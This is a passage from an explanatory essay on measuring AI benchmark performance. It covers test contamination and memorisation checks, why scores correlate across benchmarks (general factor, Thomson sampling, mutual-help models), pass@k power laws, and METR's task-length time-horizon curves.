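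Answers based on surface cues count towards *s* whenever the fresh questions contain the same cues. Fresh questions can therefore distinguish recall of particular items from other ways of answering, but not the use of cues from the use of sound procedures.

### Newly written questions

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied this logic to GSM8K, a public test of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. The new problems matched the old ones in number of solution steps and size of answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test was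 probably no harder.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. In the formula, those results correspond to having memorised about an eighth of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues doubted that leaked questions were the whole explanation. Developers can also produce a gap by training on similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on GSM8K.

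The leading models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed GSM8K from the training data for that model alone.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, using CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers. The model scored 83.2 percent on the original questions and 85.1 percent on rewritten ones, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A companion page, *Benchmark Contamination*, adds that most of the original items were in the training data and that Anthropic rewrote 100 of them.

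The model can clearly answer most such questions without having seen them, but it is less clear that it answered the originals this way. If it had memorised a third of them, its expected drop on the rewritten questions would be only about 5 points, and the standard error of a score on 100 questions is about 3.6 points. All the models Anthropic tested did slightly better on the rewritten questions, which suggests these were a little easier and could have hidden a small drop. Anthropic left out the score for MMMU-Pro, another test with images, because it found equivalent variants too hard to make.

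### Altered names, numbers and wording

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic (2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Scores fell consistently across 25 models, and the paper took this as a sign that the models could not genuinely reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic.

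Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For five of the eight, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other formats for the prompt's worked examples. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, which suggests that it had more trouble with calculation than with setting up the problem. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose drops seemed to come purely from patterns learned in training.

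The 12 models without a significant change may still do worse on the variants. A model that solves 80 of the 100 original problems has a standard error of up to 4 points on that score, however many variants it attempts, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. But the drops in 25 models are not independent evidence, because every model was tested on the same 100 originals. If these happened to be easier than their variants, all the models' scores would tend to drop together.

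Testing models with a known training history is one way to separate the effect of harder wording from that of lost recall. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses published results from 74 versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on known material. It measures how much each version's score dropped when the questions were reworded, and compares that with the drop for a clean Llama 2. The drop was about 19 points larger than the clean model's for versions trained on the test questions, and about 1 point smaller for the two trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions.

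Subtracting the clean models' drop mattered most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Clean models scored about 21 points lower on its reworded questions, and an evaluator without a clean baseline would have mistaken that drop for memorisation. The method missed models trained on the reworded questions, because they had memorised the comparison set. A 33-point gap between their scores on the reworded questions and on newly generated ones revealed this memorisation.

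Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the test hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, with a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a ranking can also stay the same when all the models have memorised a similar share of the test.

Results for newer models are less clear. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One set of rewordings described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models lost 7 points on average on this set, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost nearly 15 each. Some of the loss may reflect harder questions, since a model must also work out what each description refers to. GPT-4o itself gained 9 points on the plainer paraphrases. With 100 questions,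 the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so changes of this size in a single model are hard to interpret.

### Searching for leaked questions

Where the training data are public, researchers can look for the test questions directly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched 1 percent of the main training text of Olmo 3, an open model, and all the data from its later training stages. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, even if it was worded differently. They found duplicates for 76 percent of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python tasks. Developers' usual filters catch copied text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

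For closed models, evaluators have to look for signs of memorization in the answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one method that uses the order of the questions in a published test file. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If a model does assign it a higher probability, the file was in its training data, though the method misses questions that entered the training data individually.

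Asking a model to fill in missing text is easier but harder to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asked models to supply it. They counted 72.5 percent of MMLU questions as memorised, while a web search had flagged only 13.8 percent. The 72.5 percent figure is probably too high, because a good reader can often guess a missing word from context. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides a better baseline by using newly generated problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden options much less often on these than on existing tests, but still guessed some, possibly by following a pattern in the options.

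A model's failure to reproduce a question is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised it. *KMMMU* (2026), a test built from Korean exams, gave three leading models the first 35 percent of each question and found no strong sign that memorised questions explained their scores. But the models usually didn't try to continue the text faithfully, so this check could have missed many memorised questions.

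OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of recall in recent models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model repairs real open-source software and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original repair or specific details of the task text.

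OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some hidden tests require a particular name that the task description never mentions. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. The model still had to write working code, but it recalled a detail that it could hardly have worked out. The formula with *m* and *s* doesn't cover such a case, because it treats each answer as either recalled or solved.

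OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the new test's tasks were broken. Replacing a leaked test can therefore change the score for reasons unrelated to recall.

### When leaked questions improve answers to fresh ones

So far, leaked questions have raised only *m*, but Spiesberger and colleagues showed that they can also raise *s*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a test's questions, either as exact copies or as new versions with the same underlying problem, then tested it on both halves. They did this with MBPP and with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. For each, they also ran a related test to see whether any improvement carried over.

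| Test and extra training | Half used in training (%) | Held-out half (%) | Related test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, new versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on exact copies of MBPP questions produced the pattern the formula describes, with a large gain on the questions seen and almost none on the others. On MuSR, the gain was equally large on the seen and unseen halves. An evaluator who compared old and fresh MuSR questions would find no gap and might conclude that the leak had no effect, although it had raised the score by about 20 points.

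The training examples came with worked solutions by a stronger model, so Olmo 3 may have learned a method for the kind of story MuSR uses. Its flat score on the related test suggests that the method was narrow, but this is weak evidence because the score was close to chance. Training on new versions of MBPP problems, by contrast, raised its score on the related programming test by nearly 12 points, which looks more like ordinary learning.

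*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation of how a narrow skill might arise. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, but a model that has seen 10,000 may be able to complete a familiar pattern. Neither model can recall the answer to a new problem. To tell the two models apart, evaluators need questions that require the same reasoning but depart from the pattern, and they need to predict specifically where following the pattern would give a wrong answer.

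### Disabling weights linked to an ability

Evaluators can also intervene on the model instead of the questions. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out which abilities ten common benchmarks depend on. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every weight θ in the network, they then estimated how much setting it to zero would change the error *L* on those questions:

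importance ≈ |(∂*L*/∂θ) · θ|

They set to zero the most important 1.024 percent of the weights in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. This kind of removal is called an ablation. They repeated it for each ability, ran the benchmarks again and calculated

impact = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

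An impact of 1 means that the model falls to chance, and 0 means that nothing changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the weights for quantitative reasoning reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3 to 74.2 percent. Kim and colleagues report an impact of 0.060 for this ablation and 0.091 for long-term knowledge. (These figures fit the accuracies only if chance is about 25 percent, although the study sets it at zero for GSM8K. Using zero would make all the GSM8K impacts about a third smaller but leave their order unchanged.)

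This result is not evidence about *m*, although it seems to suggest that a test of arithmetic depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The long-term knowledge questions test facts such as the capital of Australia, not answers to GSM8K problems. A model may need stored facts even to solve a new word problem, for example that a week has seven days. The difference between the two ablations is also only about 22 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions.

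The ablation shows that the removed weights contribute to the score, which accuracy alone could not show. It is less clear that those weights are specific to the named ability. All ten ablations reduced the GSM8K score, with impacts between 0.044 and 0.091, as we'd expect if each one also damaged something that most questions need. The question sets share a format and came from the same language model, so the most important weights for different abilities may overlap. Human experts matched 92 percent of a sample of questions to the intended ability, but this doesn't show that the weights are specific to that ability. Ablating equal numbers of random weights, and of weights that matter for language in general, would help separate specific from general damage. The mussel removal had a similar problem, because the mussels were also a habitat.

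Evaluators could test for recall by running an ablation on both old and fresh questions. Removing weights that store particular answers should lower the score much more on the old questions than on the fresh ones, while removing weights that a general procedure uses should lower both scores.

Measuring models' internal activity, without any ablation, can also reveal differences that their scores don't show. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B have similar scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Mistral-7B's internal activity is spread over more dimensions. Chakraborty and colleagues infer that the models use different internal strategies. The measurement doesn't establish this, because two networks could carry out the same procedure with differently distributed activity. To test the inference,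 researchers would first need to propose a definite procedure for each model and work out what activity it should produce.

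## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A model that beats another at mathematics, for example, usually beats it at coding and science too. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked the models they had in common, with at least five shared models for every pair of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 0 would mean unrelated rankings. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

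Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because each model has a single general ability that every test measures. Psychologists have argued for a century over the same inference about people, because other mechanisms produce the same correlations.

### One factor behind many scores

Suppose that many models take four tests, and their scores correlate as follows.

| | Algebra | Coding | Science | Law |
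|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Law | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for such a table. Here one factor is enough. If its correlations with the tests, called loadings, are 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for coding, 0.7 for science and 0.6 for law, then multiplying any two loadings gives the correlation between those two tests. For algebra and coding, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

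A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. In this example, the first component captures 67 percent. The share depends on the number of tests as well as on their correlations. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, it is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

Even unrelated tests therefore give a share of 20 percent when there are five of them, but only 4 percent when there are 24.

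Analyses of real scores agree that the first factor or component is large but disagree on how large. Ilić and Gignac published an early one, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, in 2023. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Three more appeared in 2026: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt.

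| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 | 24 | 70 |

The highest figure comes from the fewest models and tests. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made its data look more orderly than they are. The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023 where Ilić and Gignac found one, and Kearns kept five using a standard criterion.

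According to Ilić and Gignac, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's test scores. The figures for AI models are higher, but samples of models mix small with large and old with new. This is like pooling six-year-olds with adults, which would produce very high correlations between tests because the adults would do better on all of them. The higher figures therefore do not mean that models have a more general kind of intelligence.

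### Three mechanisms that give the same correlations

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that one general ability, *g*, contributes to every mental test score. Each score is a person's *g* times the test's loading, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, as in the table. Any two columns are therefore proportional, apart from the entries where a test is paired with itself. For example, 0.63/0.54 equals 0.56/0.48. Spearman took this proportionality as evidence for *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy.

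Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. Each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so nothing was common to all ten. If two tests use *n*₁ and *n*₂ dice and share *c* of them, their scores correlate at

*c*/√(*n*₁*n*₂)

Thomson and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor even though there was none. One pair of tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 0.244. In a comparison set that did have a general factor, the same pair correlated at 0.236. The average difference between the two sets' correlations was 0.016. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys to begin to tell the two sets apart, so a class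 of 36 was far too small.

Thomson chose these overlaps by hand. In his later version of the theory, each test uses a random sample from a large pool of small abilities. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities that vary independently from one model to the next, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them. Two tests then share about 250 abilities. The covariance of their scores is the variance of the shared part, 250, and the variance of each score is 500, so the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but about 95 percent of pairs would have correlations between 0.47 and 0.53.

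A model's 1,000 abilities would be independent of one another, yet the first principal component of ten such tests would capture about 55 percent of the variance. In a commentary on the dispute, Tredoux (2025) shows more generally that tests drawing on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the pool correlate at about √(*p*₁*p*₂). For the correlation to match Epoch AI's median of 0.73, each test would have to draw on nearly three quarters of the pool.

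Tredoux objects that a pool of abilities that can contribute to any test is just general ability divided into parts. The arithmetic partly supports this. The total of all 1,000 abilities correlates with each test at about 0.71, and 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5, so the total behaves like Spearman's factor. As the pool grows, the random variation in overlap disappears and the two theories predict identical correlations, so collecting more correlation data would not distinguish them. They still make different predictions about interventions, because in Thomson's theory there is no single thing a developer could improve to raise every score.

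Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, report other objections to Thomson's theory. For example, brain damage sometimes destroys one skill and spares the rest, whereas overlapping pools predict broad losses. Their own explanation is that abilities help each other grow. They took ecologists' equations for competing species and made the interactions mostly helpful:

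d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability *j*. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ. With two abilities that help each other equally, this gives

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *MK*₂)/(1 − *M*²)

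and the same for *x*₂ with *K*₁ and *K*₂ swapped. If *K*₁ and *K*₂ vary independently and by the same amount, the final abilities correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²). An *M* of 0.27 gives a correlation of 0.5, the same as the half-pool example, although the two abilities share no parts and start out uncorrelated.

Van der Maas and colleagues compare this to a survey of lakes. If lakes with cleaner water also had more kinds of plants and animals, factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists could explain it by the ways in which parts of a lake affect each other, without a single underlying "energy". (Real ecosystems also contain a lot of competition, so such a survey might not find all-positive correlations.)

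### Compute, dates, data and targets

For AI models, the common cause may be training compute rather than an ability. Suppose that two otherwise unrelated skills each correlate with training compute at 0.85. Across models, the skills will then correlate with each other at 0.85², or about 0.72. This is Spearman's formula with compute in place of *g*. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that within a family of models, the first principal component of benchmark scores rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

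Kearns estimated how much of the correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks is due to model size. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's parameter count lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but adjusting for it does not fully control for compute, which also depends on how much text a model trains on.

Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. When Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each test, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and the correlations were all still positive. Large and small models released in the same month can still differ in compute, so these correlations may not reflect a general ability either.

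Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise. It accounted for 92 percent of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 percent among seven released in the following six months. This is weak evidence because the groups are small. Scores also rose fast during the year the earlier group covers, so release date may account for some of the 92 percent.

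Training data can make scores rise together if some developers have better data for every task. But *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) ranked bodies of training text by accuracy on different tasks and found that the order reversed from task to task, so the differences do not fit a single scale of quality. Data that every model shares may teach all of them the same combinations of skills, but it can't explain why some models beat others.

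Developers also try to score well on the same tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* argues that public rankings encourage developers to optimise for benchmark scores, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do this, by selecting training documents that resemble benchmark questions. A rich developer could work separately on every popular benchmark, and its scores would then rise together even if progress on one test never helped with another.

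Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Its evidence for the contingent explanation is the second component in its data, nicknamed "Claudiness". Several of Anthropic's Claude models score high on it, and GPT-5 scores lowest. Models with high scores tend to do relatively well on tasks where they act as agents and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. This is consistent with Anthropic focusing on coding agents and that work doing little to improve other skills. But the component is only borderline distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

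The two explanations make different predictions for unusual models. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. The tables above contain language models built to do many things, so the correlations in them may not hold for a specialised system. Epoch AI warns that such a model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

### Giving every model the same preparation

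If developers' uneven preparation for tests were the main reason that scores rise together, preparing every model equally should weaken the correlations. Zhang and colleagues did this with 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Before testing the models on each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned every model on the same training examples for that benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

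The correlations became stronger after the fine-tuning. Two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76 percent of the time before it and about 88 percent afterwards. The study reports this agreement as average Kendall's tau values of 0.52 and 0.76. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70 to 86 percent, and from 74 to 93 percent among Alibaba's Qwen models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also made rankings on related benchmarks more similar, using a method that needs no training examples.

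Uneven preparation had therefore reduced the measured agreement between scores instead of creating it. This is the best evidence here against targeted training as the main source of the common factor, at least in smaller open models. However, a short round of fine-tuning may not cancel everything a developer did during pre-training, and the largest commercial models could be different.

Fine-tuning does not seem to have created the agreement either. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after the models were released. For models without instruction training, this measure, taken before any fine-tuning, was a good guide to how they ranked on the benchmarks after it.

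The experiment does not show that the common factor is an ability, because differences in pre-training compute could also produce it. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rose with compute. Its share was even larger among the Qwen models, as we would expect from this explanation, since models from one developer probably differ less in other respects. Repeating the experiment on models trained with equal compute would show how much of the factor remains.

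### Training one skill and watching the others

Testing whether training on one skill improves others could distinguish between the remaining explanations. In the half-pool example, training that raises all 500 abilities behind one test by the same amount raises the score on another test by half as much. If developers improve each skill separately, the other score does not change. In Spearman's model, training may improve only the specific part of one test, but if it improves *g*, every score rises in proportion to its loading on *g*.

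Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments were a small test of this kind. The gain from training on story puzzles did not carry over to a related test, but training on new versions of programming problems did raise a related score. Transfer evidently depends on the skill and the training examples, but one related test per skill is too few to distinguish a general ability from overlapping smaller ones. With dozens of other tests, researchers could check whether scores on the same tests always rise most, as expected if there is a general ability, or whether the pattern of gains changes with the skill they train, as expected if smaller abilities overlap unevenly.

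The mutual-help model predicts that abilities become correlated only as they grow. Following one AI model through training would not be enough to test this, because nearly all its skills would improve whether or not they helped each other. Researchers could train many copies on different mixtures of data and compare them at the same stage of training. They could also withhold the data for one skill and see whether the others grow more slowly. Krakauer's comparison of successive releases can't replace these experiments, because it compares finished models and doesn't track how skills grow within each one.

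## Success curves averaged over unequal tasks

Many small abilities added together can produce correlations that seem to come from one general ability. Averaging over many tasks can also produce a smooth curve that no single task follows. Two prominent curves in AI evaluation are such averages. One shows how success rises as a model makes more attempts at the same problems, and the other shows how success falls as tasks get longer.

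### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Each extra attempt multiplies the probability of total failure by 1 − *p*, so this probability falls exponentially. If *p* is 0.5, it is 0.2 percent after nine attempts.

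The average over a whole set of problems improves much more slowly. For several models, its negative logarithm roughly follows a power law:

−ln(average pass@*k*) ≈ *ak*⁻ᵇ

When the success rate is close to 1, its negative logarithm is nearly the same as the failure rate. For example, a success rate of 0.95 gives 0.051. If *b* is 0.5, halving the negative logarithm takes four times as many attempts each time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the average success rate can improve this slowly even when every problem improves exponentially.

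The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After *k* attempts, the average share of problems still unsolved is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10 percent after nine attempts and 1 percent after 99. The model soon solves the easy problems, so the unsolved ones are increasingly the hard ones. A first attempt succeeds half the time, but an attempt at a problem the model has failed nine times succeeds only once in 11. No problem's *p* changes, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model gets worse at a problem the longer it tries.

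Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the density of *p* across problems is close to *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, then for large *k*

−ln(average pass@*k*) ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given *b*. To see why, note that (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to exp(−*kp*) when *p* is small. The average failure rate is then roughly the integral of *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹ exp(−*kp*) over *p*, and substituting *u* = *kp* takes a factor of *k*⁻ᵇ outside the integral. The even spread is the case where *b* and *C* are both 1. The theorem also holds in reverse, under mild conditions: a power law with exponent *b* requires a density proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero. When *b* is below 1, this density rises steeply towards zero, so the benchmark contains many problems that the model almost never solves.

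Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation with existing data from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each of seven models had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The fitted *b* rose with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. The largest model's fitted curve gives a success rate of 1.6 percent after one attempt, 47 percent after 100 and 87 percent after 10,000.

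On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially. This was almost guaranteed, because the attempts were independent and the method for estimating pass@*k* uses only the number of successes among them. The distribution of *p*, which is more informative, had the predicted concentration near zero, and exponents calculated from it closely matched those fitted to the average curve. Both calculations use the same attempts, so the match shows that unequal problems are enough to explain the curve, but it doesn't test a new prediction. The theorem also describes the limit of many attempts, and the smallest model was far from that limit, with a fitted success rate of only about 26 percent after 10,000 attempts.

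If attempts are independent, evaluators can therefore learn something definite from the exponent about how many very hard problems a benchmark contains for a given model, but not why they are hard. A *p* of 0.001 might mean that the model finds a valid solution once in a thousand attempts, or that it occasionally guesses the right number. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers create part of the pattern by choosing problems with a wide spread of difficulty. Solutions might also need many steps, in which case *p* is a product of many probabilities and may be roughly lognormal, like the populations in May's argument. Over a limited range, a lognormal can resemble a power law. Evaluators would have to read the attempts to tell which of these is happening.

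### Success against task length

The second curve comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In a research note, METR (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits the curve

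success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as METR (2026) stresses in a separate note on the measure's limits. The hours are those of human labour.

The formula describes the fall in success without explaining it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, and compared this to radioactive decay. Success would then fall exponentially with task length. Doubling the length would square the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failure at any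 step ended the attempt, so Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

A constant failure rate also implies that a model's 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, METR's paper reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, whereas a constant rate would make them about three times shorter. Part of this gap may come from a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. It had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which generally shortened the 80 percent horizons.

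Hamilton (2026) tested the proposal with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ʷ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. If *w* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *w* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that *w* was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, the estimate was about 0.37. Hamilton concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. Ord was persuaded, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) abandoned the constant rate for a declining one.

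### A falling rate from constant ones

A declining curve can arise even if the failure rate is constant in every task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a rate of 1 per hour. The table shows an agent's chances of success on these tasks. The apparent rate is the failure rate someone would infer from the fall in the average success rate over the latest hour.

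| Length (hours) | Success at rate 0.1 | Success at rate 1 | Average success | Apparent hourly rate | Chance that two runs of a task both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.636 | 0.45 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.477 | 0.29 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.050 | 0.395 | 0.19 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.018 | 0.344 | 0.14 | 0.225 |

The apparent rate falls from 0.45 to 0.14 although no task's rate changes. The easier kind of task accounts for 71 percent of the successes at one hour and 97 percent at four hours, so the average increasingly reflects its low rate. A Weibull curve through the first two averages has a *w* of 0.71, within the range Hamilton found for leading models.

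Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and demographers have known it since the 1970s from death rates in populations of unequally frail people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any METR curve with a *β* of 1 or less is exactly what some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates would produce. That condition holds whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent one, as it was throughout METR's original range. Failure rates that rise within each task can also produce the same curve if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. So a Weibull fit with *w* below 1 can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, however many tasks go into it. In the terms used for ecological models, this is a structural failure of identification.

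A curve with *β* above 1 is too steep for constant rates to produce if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Zhao's estimate of *β* is above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's first data release, but for only one of 20 in the second.

Comparing how well different curves fit doesn't help much either. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. METR tried eleven alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones changed its 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's own formula with the same *β* for every model best predicted left-out tasks, but several others, including the Weibull, did nearly as well. The curves disagree far more outside the well-measured middle. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon from the Weibull is a twentieth of the one from METR's formula.

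A strange result in METR's note also shows how much the choice of formula matters. Changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowers its estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted the same kind of curve to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats it as a convenient summary and not as a description of how reasoning breaks down.

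### Tasks of the same length

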